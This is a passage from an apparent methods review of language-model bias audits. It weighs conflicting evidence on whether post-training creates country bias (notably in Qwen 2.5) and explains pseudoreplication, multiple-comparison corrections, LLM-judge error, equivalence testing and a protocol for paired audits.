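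The clearest result is for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In English, its base version scored −0.15 log-odds on favouring China, which is not significantly different from zero, while its chat version scored +2.91. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 46 and 95 percent. In a further test, the chat version scored +3.09 when asked who acted more justifiably and −3.11 when asked who acted less justifiably, so a habit of answering "China" cannot explain the result.

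The other Chinese models changed much less.

| Model | Base | Chat | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training shifted six of the seven models in the direction associated with the developer's country or region. Their conclusion fits the models' attitudes to China better than it fits favouring the developer's own country. The chat version of Mistral, a French model, scored −1.46 on favouring France when prompted in English, and favoured France (+0.45) only when prompted in French.

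Qwen's preference does not seem to depend on facts about real countries. Among eight invented countries, the chat version rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest. The preference kept the same direction under three other wordings of the question. Telling the model to be as neutral as possible reduced the score from +3.09 to +1.37.

### Which scenarios and models counted

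These scores come from 31 of the 79 scenarios. Bladon and Bent kept a scenario only if reversing the question also reversed the preferred country in at least 70 percent of 42 model-language combinations. They reasoned that a scenario without this reversal measured a quirk of wording or position.

The same models' answers were used both to choose which scenarios to keep and to produce the results. This filter favours scenarios in which models have a clear preference, so it can make the typical preference look stronger than it was across the original 79. It doesn't favour either side, since a consistent preference against China passes as easily as one for it.

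The filter probably matters little for Qwen. A stricter 90 percent threshold kept 18 scenarios and gave the chat version +3.05. A looser 50 percent threshold kept 75 and left the effects "directionally unchanged", though Bladon and Bent don't report how large they were. The small shifts for Baichuan and Yi are more doubtful. An auditor could avoid the problem by choosing scenarios with one set of models and measuring bias in another.

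Bladon and Bent also used consistency to decide which models to include. They dropped DeepSeek's 7B model because its scores on the two opposite questions did not move in opposite directions across scenarios. The correlation between them was +0.91 for the base version and +0.06 for the chat version, compared with −0.62 for Qwen's chat version. Dropping the model was reasonable, but its results show that a base model can fail to follow this kind of question and could score near zero on country bias for that reason. Reporting the same correlation for every base model would help show how much of the apparent neutrality comes from this failure.

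Some models also put very little probability on A or B. Mistral's base version assigned the two answers a combined probability of 0.04 percent, and its chat version assigned them 9 percent in English. The chat version's score of −2.77 describes how that 9 percent was split, with roughly 0.5 percentage points for China and 8.5 for the other country. The remaining 91 percent went to other text.

A model can give A and B low probability because of how it formats answers, rather than because it is reluctant to choose. GLM's chat version began every answer with a new line, and Yi's often began with a bracket. When Bladon and Bent supplied those characters, both models answered A or B almost every time. The correction also reversed the result for Yi. Without it, post-training appeared to move Yi towards China, so all seven models would have seemed to shift towards their developers' countries.

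The result for Qwen is strong, but the pattern across developers is only suggestive because it rests on seven models. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, at least six of the seven would go in the same direction with probability 0.125. A t-test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but it includes GLM, whose base version Bladon and Bent suspect was already trained on chatbot-style data. Without GLM, the same test on the shifts they report gives a p-value of about 0.07, and without Mistral as well, about 0.17.

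Qwen's large score also shrank when the model wrote a short explanation before choosing. On a scale from −1 to +1, its choices averaged +0.03, so it picked China barely more often than the other country. The log-odds at the moment of choosing still favoured China by 0.84.

Bladon and Bent attribute the even split to a habit of choosing B. When China was country B, Qwen argued for China, and when they reversed the countries, it argued for Indonesia. But reversing the countries in a fixed story also reverses their roles, so country B behaved the same way both times. A model that judged countries only by their conduct would give the same two answers. Comparing versions with the aggressor first to versions with the defender first would show which explanation is right.

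### The case that instruction tuning reduces it

Elbouanani and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They found that it reduces the size of bias and that base models are already biased in the same direction.

This audit has 1.9 billion data points. About 177 million of them concern countries, which comes from putting 228 countries and territories into 4,050 sentences and running each resulting sentence through 16 models in three languages and four prompt styles. The audit averages the scores for each country before testing for significance, so the tests do not treat every data point as independent.

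The models classified a sentence about one country instead of choosing between two. They judged whether the country's action was credible, how serious its breach of international law was, how urgent a humanitarian crisis was, or whether the sentence was positive about the country. GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences, which were meant to have one clear answer regardless of the country named.

Some sentences leave room for disagreement. In one that counts as "not credible", a country hastily sets up a taskforce that has little chance of achieving much before its mandate expires, but this could be a sincere effort with too little time. The models' accuracy also suggests that some sentences were ambiguous. Even with the best style of prompt, their F1 score for countries, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.781. The models may have misclassified clear sentences, but when a sentence was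 unclear, what they had learned about the country could more easily influence their answers.

The researchers checked whether invented sentences give realistic results by comparing them with real news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checks. Names that scored well in the invented sentences generally scored well in the real texts too, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.98. This supports the method for politicians, parties, companies and news sources, but none of the comparisons involved countries.

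Western industrialised countries averaged +0.277 and the Global South −0.053. The Scandinavian countries and Switzerland were near the top, while authoritarian states and countries in conflict were near the bottom. Scores also varied by task. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 on breaches of international law, where models also gave low scores to the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Prompting in Chinese or Russian did not raise the scores for China or Russia.

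### What the bias score measures

These scores are not probabilities. For each country *e* and sentence *j*, Elbouanani and colleagues give every possible label a weight, such as 2 for "credible" and 1 for "not credible", and average the weights using the model's probabilities. Call the result s(e, j). They then compare it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all countries' results on that sentence:

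δ(e, j) = [s(e, j) − μ(j)] / σ(j).

A country's bias score is the average of δ over all the sentences.

Dividing by the standard deviation hides the size of the effect. In this invented example, the first sentence makes it obvious that the country is not credible, and the second is ambiguous.

| Country | "Credible", clear sentence | Score | "Credible", ambiguous sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
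| A | 1.2% | +1.41 | 70% | +1.41 |
| B | 1.0% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 1.0% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| D | 0.8% | −1.41 | 30% | −1.41 |

Countries A and D are 0.4 percentage points apart on the first sentence and 40 points apart on the second, but their scores are identical. The first difference would almost never change a decision.

Some of the real differences are large enough to matter. North Korea's F1 score was 0.10 below average overall and 0.16 below average on credibility, so its name led models to choose more wrong labels. Most countries' scores were close to the average.

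The formula also makes models harder to compare, because it rescales each sentence separately for each model. A model whose answers depend heavily on the country gets no higher scores on a sentence than one whose answers barely change. A country's average score is extreme only if the country ranks consistently high or consistently low across sentences. The score therefore measures how consistently a model ranks countries, and is a poor measure of how strongly the country affects its answers.

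Suppose an audit includes only Sweden and Algeria. A base model's probability of "credible" is 0.2 percentage points higher for Sweden on every sentence, so Sweden's bias score is +1. The chat version favours Sweden by 20 points on three-quarters of the sentences and Algeria by 20 points on the rest. Post-training has therefore halved Sweden's bias score to +0.5, even though its average advantage in raw probability has grown 50-fold, from 0.2 to 10 points.

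### Two numbers that appear twice

The evidence that instruction tuning reduces bias has another problem. Elbouanani and colleagues report the same two numbers, 0.346 for instructed models and 0.432 for base models, for both the variation in bias between languages and the overall size of the bias. But the effect sizes differ, at 0.434 for the variation and 0.086 for the overall size.

Two different quantities are very unlikely to match to three decimal places for both groups of models, so one pair is probably a copying error. The numbers fit the comparison between languages better, since the paper's other figures for variation between languages are 0.246 and 0.375, while its other averages for the size of bias lie between 0.074 and 0.217.

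Even if the numbers are right, an effect size of 0.086 is negligible by the paper's own standard, under which a "small" effect starts at 0.2. The same paragraph describes the base models' bias as "attenuated", meaning weaker, but by these numbers it is stronger. The paper's charts offer some support for its claim, as it describes the base versions of Llama 3 70B and two Qwen3 models as further from neutral than their instructed versions. But the overall size of the reduction is unknown.

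### Why the audits may disagree

The choice of models can't fully explain why the two audits conflict, since both include the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B and the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B.

Model size does not clearly explain the conflict either. Elbouanani and colleagues found more bias in larger models, and Marcuzzi and colleagues found that forced choices became more lopsided with size on three of their five gender benchmarks. Bladon and Bent tested only small models, which could affect how much bias they found. But size would explain the conflict only if it changed the direction of post-training's effect, and neither audit tests that.

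Reluctance to answer could distort the results for Mistral and for Llama 3, whose chat version put only 55 percent of its probability on A or B in English. It doesn't explain Qwen's results, because both versions almost always answered.

Forced choice is a more promising explanation. Bladon and Bent's incidents leave open who was right and the model has to pick a side, whereas Elbouanani and colleagues' sentences are supposed to settle the answer. Marcuzzi and colleagues found the largest preferences when models had to choose without a settled answer, and no significant difference between the two forms of question when the answer was settled. All their models had been post-trained, so they could not test whether post-training causes the preference. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites studies in which post-training increased models' preference for female and Black job applicants,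 and others in which it reduced openly expressed bias but left indirect bias in place. The effect of post-training on social bias seems to depend on how researchers measure it.

Base models may also have preferences that a bare question doesn't bring out. Elbouanani and colleagues included example answers in some of their prompts, which can help a base model do the task. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training might make an existing bias measurable instead of creating it.

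The base models in the two audits differ less than the headline claims suggest. All seven of Bladon and Bent's base models leaned against China, though Qwen's lean was not significant. They call six of them near-neutral, but the lowest of those scored −0.73, or odds of about 2 to 1 against China. Both sets of results are compatible with pretraining giving models a weak preference for Western countries, which post-training then strengthens, weakens or, in Qwen's case, reverses.

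### An experiment that could decide

Bladon and Bent suggest testing a model whose developer has released a copy from every stage of training. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested such a model, Olmo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, but not on countries. They asked it to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, and checked whether its most common answer stayed the same when they placed the question in 30 everyday situations.

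Favourites that survived rewording changed little, from 9.8 percent of questions after pretraining to 12.6 percent at the end of training, while those that depended on the wording rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent. If country preferences behave the same way, an audit that uses one style of question could find that post-training creates bias, while an audit that averages over a thousand sentences could find that the bias was already present after pretraining.

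*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, through post-training on a standard test of stereotypes. The model's nationality score barely changed, from 0.565 after the first stage to 0.569 near the end. This comparison misses any change during that first stage, when the model learned from example answers and where Vo and colleagues saw the largest single increase.

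For countries, an auditor could test each stage of Olmo 3 on the same border incidents in two formats, one asking which of two countries acted more justifiably and the other asking whether a single country's action was justified. Each format would need versions in which the text settles the answer and versions in which it doesn't, with every combination of role and order, both questions, and the option of a neutral answer. All the stages should get the same prompts, including a few worked examples. Some incidents should have one side plainly at fault, to check that the base model understands the task. The auditor would report raw probabilities alongside any standardised score.

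If post-training creates the preference, a base model that passes the comprehension check should show little of it in either format, and the preference should appear at a later stage in both. If forced choice is responsible, the preference should grow only when the model has to compare two countries. If the base model already shows the preference once the prompt contains examples, post-training only made it easier to measure. Olmo is American, so testing whether the direction of the preference depends on the developer would require a Chinese model with similar releases.

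A first check would need no new prompts, because Elbouanani and colleagues recorded the probability of every label for both versions of Llama 3 8B. Comparing the gaps between countries with and without dividing by the standard deviation would show whether post-training made the gaps smaller or only less consistent.

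## Repeated prompts, multiple comparisons and statistical power

Running another thousand prompts costs an auditor very little, so audits of language models can include far more prompts than the 4,870 résumés in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The audit of countries, politicians and companies by Elbouanani and colleagues has 1.9 billion data points. But prompts that reuse the same few names add less evidence than the same number of prompts with different names, and an auditor who runs hundreds of tests will find some differences by chance. Even with thousands of prompts, an audit can be too imprecise to detect a bias that matters.

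### Counting independent cases

Suppose an auditor picks ten names that signal a Black applicant and ten that signal a White one, puts each into 500 prompts, and collects 10,000 answers from a hiring model. All 10,000 answers count towards a conclusion about those 20 names, but for a conclusion about Black and White names in general, the auditor has a sample of 20. Treating the answers as 10,000 independent cases would be **pseudoreplication**, which means counting repeated measurements of the same names or templates as new cases. Kong's 55,440 swaps, for example, came from only 60 names.

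Repeated measurements add less information because answers about the same name tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in the answers that comes from differences between names. With *m* answers per name, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If *m* is 500 and ρ is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98. The 10,000 answers are then worth about 10,000 / 10.98 = 911 independent ones.

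If the model answers yes half the time, even a correlation of 0.02 means that the yes rates of individual names vary with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the two groups is then 3.3 points, while an auditor who assumed 10,000 independent answers would calculate 1.0. A gap of 3 points would look highly significant with the smaller standard error (p = 0.003) but would not be significant with the larger one.

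More prompts about the same names hardly help, as the table shows for ρ = 0.02.

| Names | Prompts per name | Total answers | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 10.98 | 911 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 100.98 | 990 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 1.98 | 5,051 |

With 20 names, the last column can never exceed 20 / 0.02 = 1,000.

Rerunning an identical prompt often adds even less information. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of coding models, ran every task 13 times and found design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. At the upper end, 13 runs provided little more information than one. In a simulation of social media users, *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that models' answers to identical prompts were effectively deterministic.

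### Names and templates as samples

In 1973, Herbert Clark criticised psychologists who had made the same mistake with words. They tested a few words on many people and then generalised to the whole language, although other words might have given a different result. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny made a similar argument in 2012 about social psychology, where an experiment may use only a few faces or names.

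One remedy is to treat the names as a random factor, meaning a sample from a larger set, instead of a fixed factor, which limits the conclusion to the names tested. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose models deliberately and don't want to generalise to all of them.

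Templates need the same treatment as names. In a paired audit, a template that makes every applicant look good cancels out, because both groups get it. But the gap may differ between templates, for example if it is larger for sales jobs than for nursing jobs. With *a* names per group, *t* templates and *r* runs of each prompt, the variance of the estimated gap is roughly

2σ²(names)/a + σ²(template gaps)/t + 2σ²(noise)/(a × t × r).

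Adding runs reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from noise. Suppose there are 10 names per group, 50 templates and 10 runs, with standard deviations of 7 points for names, 7 for template gaps and 50 for noise. The standard error is 3.43 points. Doubling the runs reduces it to 3.36, while doubling the names reduces it to 2.53.

The simplest analysis averages the answers for each entity before testing for significance, as Elbouanani and colleagues did for their 228 countries, 984 politicians and 1,200 companies. This suits claims about groups of countries, but not their claim that instruction tuning reduces bias. Only four of their 16 models are base models, and a p-value calculated from hundreds of entities doesn't reflect how much the result might change with four different base models.

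An auditor can also keep every answer and adjust the standard error for clusters of related ones. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which tests models for human illusions about time, does this for 6,684 paired scenarios built from 115 templates. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

SE(clustered)² = SE(independent)² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

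Here *s* is the score for one prompt (in a paired audit, the paired difference), s̄ is the average of all *n* scores, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scores in the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The formula becomes unreliable with few clusters, so an audit with 20 names would need a small-sample adjustment.

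When answers cluster by both name and template, auditors often use a mixed-effects regression, which estimates both sources of variation together. Vohra and Ravikiran had five recent models assess job applications, loan applications and medical triage cases that differed only in the name. Their regressions allow some profiles and some names to score higher than others overall. That alone doesn't allow the racial gap to vary between profiles, which matters because there were only 12 profiles for each subject. As a check, they repeated the analysis leaving out each profile and each name in turn.

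### Hundreds of tests

Eight countries form 28 pairs, so an auditor who compares every pair on 12 tasks runs 336 tests. If the model treats all eight countries identically, about 17 of those tests (336 × 0.05 = 16.8) will be significant at the 5 percent level. These false positives can look like a pattern. Each country appears in seven pairs, so one unusual average can produce several significant results that all seem to show bias against the same country.

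There are three common corrections:

- **Bonferroni** divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. It keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 5 percent.
- **Holm** gives the same guarantee with less strict thresholds. The auditor compares the smallest of *n* p-values with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, here to 5 percent. The auditor compares the *i*-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/n and finds the last one that meets its threshold. That result and every smaller one pass. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

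The table applies them to ten invented p-values.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | Passes all three |
| 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | Passes Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Passes Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Significant only if uncorrected |
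| 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | Significant only if uncorrected |
| 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | Not significant |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | Not significant |
| 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | Not significant |
| 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | Not significant |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | Not significant |

Five results are significant without correction, three under Benjamini-Hochberg, and one under Bonferroni or Holm. If the second-smallest p-value were 0.011, it would exceed its own Benjamini-Hochberg threshold but still be significant, because the third-smallest meets its threshold.

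Holm never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni, so it is usually the better choice when even one false accusation would do serious harm. Benjamini-Hochberg suits an audit that looks for problems to investigate further. With either method, the auditor has to count every test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison the user ran, not just the ones they might want to report.

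### Three cases

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, told four models to answer multiple-choice questions as a particular kind of person, such as a woman or a refugee. They compared ten pairs of personas in 18 subjects for each model, a total of 720 tests, and found five significant differences. Two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, but the correction accounted only for the number of persona pairs within each category (one for sex, six for ethnicity and three for migrant status), not for all 720 tests.

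Chance alone could produce up to 36 significant results in 720 tests, so five are no evidence that personas affect accuracy. They also aren't strong evidence that personas have no effect. Each test used 100 questions, and with the version of McNemar's test given earlier, a result can be significant only if at least six answers change, so a five-point difference in accuracy could not have been significant.

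Sorokovikova and colleagues' salary experiment gave a very different result. In the prompts, users stated their sex, ethnicity or migrant status and asked what salary to request. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. They mention no correction for multiple comparisons, but chance can't plausibly explain so many. However, all 30 runs used the same wording, so they don't show whether the gaps would persist if the question were worded differently.

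Sorokovikova and colleagues also propose the share of significant pairs as a possible measure of bias, but that share depends on the number of runs. With 3,000 runs instead of 30, even a difference of a few dollars could become significant, and the same model would look much more biased.

A reanalysis in *Talent or Luck?* by Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) shows that correcting for the number of tests doesn't help if the tests make the wrong comparison. They had three models explain why people of different races, religions and nationalities succeeded or failed. For each group, they added the probabilities of "effort" and "ability" and subtracted those of "difficulty" and "luck". Of the 2,940 tests in the reanalysis, 2,412 were significant without correction, 2,391 after Benjamini-Hochberg correction and 2,015 after Holm correction.

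Each test compared one group's score with zero, not with another group's score, so these numbers don't show that the models treated the groups differently. A model that credited everybody's success to effort equally could produce a significant result for every group. A test of bias would need to compare the groups directly.

Auditors can check their procedure by running it on data that contain no effect. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) looked for patterns in a model's errors, such as more mistakes on long questions. It then shuffled the errors between questions 50,000 times, so that any pattern in the shuffled data was false. A Benjamini-Hochberg screen with a 10 percent limit found at least one false pattern in 4.6 to 6.6 percent of the shuffled datasets, depending on the benchmark. The paper's own method did so in 9.9 to 23.0 percent. Requiring each pattern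 to reappear in a separate set of questions reduced these rates to 1.4 to 1.6 percent for the screen and 2.6 to 8.5 percent for the paper's method.

The same check works for a name audit, but the auditor must shuffle the group labels between names rather than between individual answers. Shuffling between answers would break up the clusters and make chance differences look smaller than they are. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 names into two groups of ten, which is enough for a test. If the auditor has several outcomes, recording the largest standardised gap in each shuffle also corrects for the number of tests and accounts for how they overlap.

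### Unreported choices

A correction for multiple comparisons can't account for unreported tests. Suppose an auditor tries five wordings, four outcomes and three models. That gives 60 possible results, and if they were independent and the models had no bias, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be about 95 percent. The auditor could report only that result as evidence of bias. A company that wanted to clear its model could instead report only a wording that shows no gap.

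*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) warns that researchers may keep revising a prompt until it supports the conclusion they want, perhaps without realising it. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes prompts as a hidden source of "researcher degrees of freedom". It found that two models made opposite kinds of error when labelling hate speech, and it recommends comparing at least two combinations of model and prompt.

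*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) measured how easily such choices produce false findings. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models in two tasks with no real effect. In one, the models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, which the researchers presumed were all written by people. In the other, the models judged on which of two consecutive days people ate fewer calories, although neither day was lower on average.

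In 73.9 percent of cases for the reviews and 72.7 percent for the diets, a combination that produced a false finding on one model did not produce one on the next model released. Thomas and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers publish their full plan in advance and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, since nobody can tailor a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. When they tried this themselves, six of seven false findings did not carry over to the new model.

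The diet result is less impressive than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false finding whenever a model picked the second day in at least 53 percent of 100 comparisons. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31 percent of the time, so about 69 percent of its false findings would disappear on any new data. The 72.7 percent figure could therefore mostly reflect chance. Thomas and colleagues also report results for other thresholds. The reviews are a cleaner test because the correct figure there is presumably zero.

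Waiting for the next model is also better suited to testing claims about language models in general than claims about one model. A bank that wants to know whether its current model is biased has to test that model, and a bias that disappears in the next release may still have harmed applicants. To test a claim about one model, the auditor can develop the prompts on one set of names and templates, then test the model once on a new set. Abeliuk and colleagues advise choosing the outcomes in advance too, because an open-ended answer can be measured in many ways, such as by its length, tone or vocabulary.

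### When a model scores the answers

Many audits use a second model, called a judge, to score long answers for qualities such as helpfulness. Researchers usually check that the judge mostly agrees with people on a sample, then run statistical tests on its scores as if they were human ratings. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that this produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

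One likely reason is that a judge in close agreement with people makes few random errors, so even a slight systematic error can become statistically significant. In a name audit, the judge may react to the names. If it rates answers to Emily slightly too high, the auditor could mistake the judge's error for a gap in the audited model's answers. Removing the names before scoring helps, but other details of the answer may still suggest the user's group.

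*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) finds that one judge's significant results could differ substantially from those of other judges, and recommends using several. This reduces the influence of any single judge but doesn't remove errors the judges share. Arawjo gives an example in which researchers combine several judges, validate them against two human raters, and still get a false result.

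Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses human ratings of a small random sample to estimate and correct the judge's error. For names *a* and *b*, the basic version is

corrected gap = judge's gap on all answers + (average of human − judge for *a*) − (average of human − judge for *b*),

where people have rated only the sample. Suppose the judge scores answers to Emily 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale. In the sample, it rates Emily's answers 0.08 points too high and Lakisha's correctly. The corrected gap is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02.

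The interval around the corrected estimate also has to account for uncertainty in the human sample. If people rated 100 answers for each name and the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the 95 percent interval would extend about 0.17 points either side of 0.02. Because that interval includes zero, the auditor could not tell which name the model favoured, even with a million judge scores.

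### What a null result can rule out

An audit that finds no significant difference may have lacked the statistical power to detect one. Power is the probability that a test finds an effect of a given size if it exists. Auditors often aim for 80 percent power, which requires an effect of at least about 2.8 standard errors. In the example with 20 names, the standard error was 3.3 points, so the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect was about 9 points. It would usually miss a gap like the 2.12 points that Gao, Jiang and Yan found in GPT-3.5-turbo. To detect a gap of 2 points with 500 prompts per name, the audit would need about 215 names in each group.

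Repantis and colleagues calculated the power of their own audits, which used 115 to 160 questions. When they simulated a true difference of 5 to 15 points in error rates, their method confirmed it less than 10 percent of the time. The method confirmed no patterns in two public benchmarks, but they acknowledge that both could contain real differences of this size.

To show that any bias is small, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor decides on the smallest effect of concern, Δ, then tests the hypothesis that the true effect favours one group by Δ or more and the hypothesis that it favours the other by Δ or more. Rejecting both at the 5 percent level supports the conclusion that the effect lies between −Δ and +Δ. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies within that range.

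Vohra and Ravikiran used this approach after none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Their models had ranked applicants in groups of four. In hiring, the first estimate of the difference between Black and White names was 0.03 positions, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to +0.20. An earlier study of charitable aid had found a penalty of 0.067 positions for Asian names, the largest ranking effect it reported. The hiring estimate was too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

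They therefore set Δ at 0.067 and collected 12,000 more ranked applications. The new estimate was 0.008 positions, and the 90 percent interval ran from about −0.04 to +0.05. They could now rule out a difference of 0.067 positions in hiring, but not in loans or triage, where the data were compatible with differences of up to 0.132 and 0.232 positions.

| Outcome | Largest difference compatible with the data | Smallest effect of concern | Conclusion |
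|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, hiring | 0.052 positions | 0.067 | Ruled out |
| Ranking, loans | 0.132 positions | 0.067 | Undecided |
| Ranking, triage | 0.232 positions | 0.067 | Undecided |

An audit that reported only statistical significance would have described all three as finding no bias. Even the hiring result is limited, because the figure of 0.067 came from another study's findings, not from a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. The estimate also averages five models, so it could hide a penalty in one of them.

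Some researchers calculate the smallest Δ that their data can rule out instead of choosing Δ beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and warns that the calculated value is only an upper bound on the effect, not proof of equivalence. If the bound is larger than the smallest effect that would matter, the result is inconclusive.

In very large audits, by contrast, effects too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) gives this as a reason for using equivalence tests with more than 11,000 paired trials. An effect can differ significantly from zero and still be small enough to pass an equivalence test, so the auditor should report its estimated size and interval.

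### Can strict correction hide real harm?

Correcting for many tests makes each one less likely to detect a real effect. A test with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level has only about 16 percent power after a Bonferroni correction for 336 tests. An audit with more tests could therefore be less likely to report any particular bias, and a company could exploit this by adding irrelevant tests. The correction was designed to protect researchers from false alarms, and it does not help people harmed by a small bias across millions of decisions.

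The correction reduces statistical power, but without it the auditor would have about 17 false positives in those 336 tests and no way to tell which they were. Some would look like bias against groups that the model treats fairly, and a company that responded to them could create a bias where none existed.

Auditors can avoid much of the loss of power by choosing one main test in advance, which then needs no correction for the exploratory ones. Pooling results across tasks also helps when a bias is small but consistent. Suppose a group is worse off by 1.5 standard errors on each of 12 tasks. None of the 12 results is significant even without correction, but if their errors are independent, the average is 5.2 standard errors from zero. The evidence is weaker if every task uses the same names, because a few unusual names could then affect all 12 results.

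An audit report should still give the estimate and interval for a result that loses significance after correction for multiple comparisons, whether the result favors or penalizes a group. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models rated job applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, with an uncorrected interval from 0.002 to 0.092. They describe this result as "below the correction threshold rather than as zero".

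Pooling can't find a bias that affects only a few cases. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested résumés with 80 Indian first names, half associated with men and half with women, and found no overall difference in scores. But some examples suggested that particular combinations of model and job might still show one. Testing every combination would require a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The auditor can instead use the existing data to choose the most worrying combinations, then test only those, using new names and résumés. The second test needs a correction only for the few combinations it includes.

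## Standards for a paired audit that supports a causal claim

Three papers from 2026 recommend ways to address different weaknesses in paired audits. To account for sensitivity to wording, *Compared to What?* recommends comparing each swap with a matched paraphrase, measuring changes in probability rather than only counting flips, using regression when auditors expect a directional effect, and testing the differences for significance. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues for each group, reporting the result for each cue separately, and examining what else each cue carries. Kong, who studied a search model, recommends keeping the direction of every change, stating which words a summary covers, and comparing name swaps with other kinds of edit.

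None of the three covers a whole audit. The protocol below puts their advice in order and adds proposals where it leaves gaps.

1. **State the estimand.** Write down the model version, task, outcome, cue and set of entities that the result will cover. This is a proposal, prompted by the problem of compound treatments.
2. **Explain why the answer should not depend on the entity.** Tonneau and colleagues did this through their choice of questions. For example, their salary questions gave the job, company, city, education and experience, so that nothing legitimate was left for race or gender to indicate.
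3. **Sample several entities and several cues.** Tonneau and colleagues recommend multiple cues, and Young and Matthews recommend multiple names per group.
4. **Check what else the model infers.** Tonneau and colleagues call this a cue audit. Before the main test, the auditor examines how strongly each cue leads the model to infer the group, how it changes the language of the prompt, and what other social traits it suggests.
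5. **Balance roles and order.** If a prompt has two parties or a list of answers, put each entity in every role and position equally often. This is a proposal based on the country audits.
6. **Add four controls.** These are reruns of an identical prompt, matched paraphrases, within-group swaps and a positive control, which changes something that ought to alter the answer. Young and Matthews recommend the reruns, and *Compared to What?* uses paraphrases and a positive control. Making within-group swaps routine is a proposal.
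7. **Fix the main tests in advance.** Preregistration is an established practice. Stating the smallest effect that would matter, before seeing any results, is a proposal for audits that hope to clear a model.
8. **Report signed effects with clustered intervals.** *Compared to What?* and Kong both recommend measures that keep direction. Kong also calculated intervals in several ways, treating name pairs, professions or templates as the clusters, to see whether the choice mattered.
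9. **Confirm the result on new prompts and entities.** This is a proposal. Kong did something related by predicting each name's effect from the other 59.

### Minimal edits or realistic cues

The advice conflicts when a cue is long. An auditor can easily find a paraphrase that changes as little text as swapping "male" for "female". But including an earlier conversation with the user adds more than a hundred words to the prompt, and no paraphrase of a 42-word question can change that much text.

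Tonneau and colleagues describe a trade-off between isolation and realism. Minimal edits better show what a model responds to, while realistic cues better show what users will experience.

A within-group swap can provide the missing baseline for realistic cues. The auditor replaces one Black user's conversation with another Black user's, then compares the resulting change in the model's output with the change caused by swapping in a White user's conversation. This works only with many conversations, because any two people differ in more than race.

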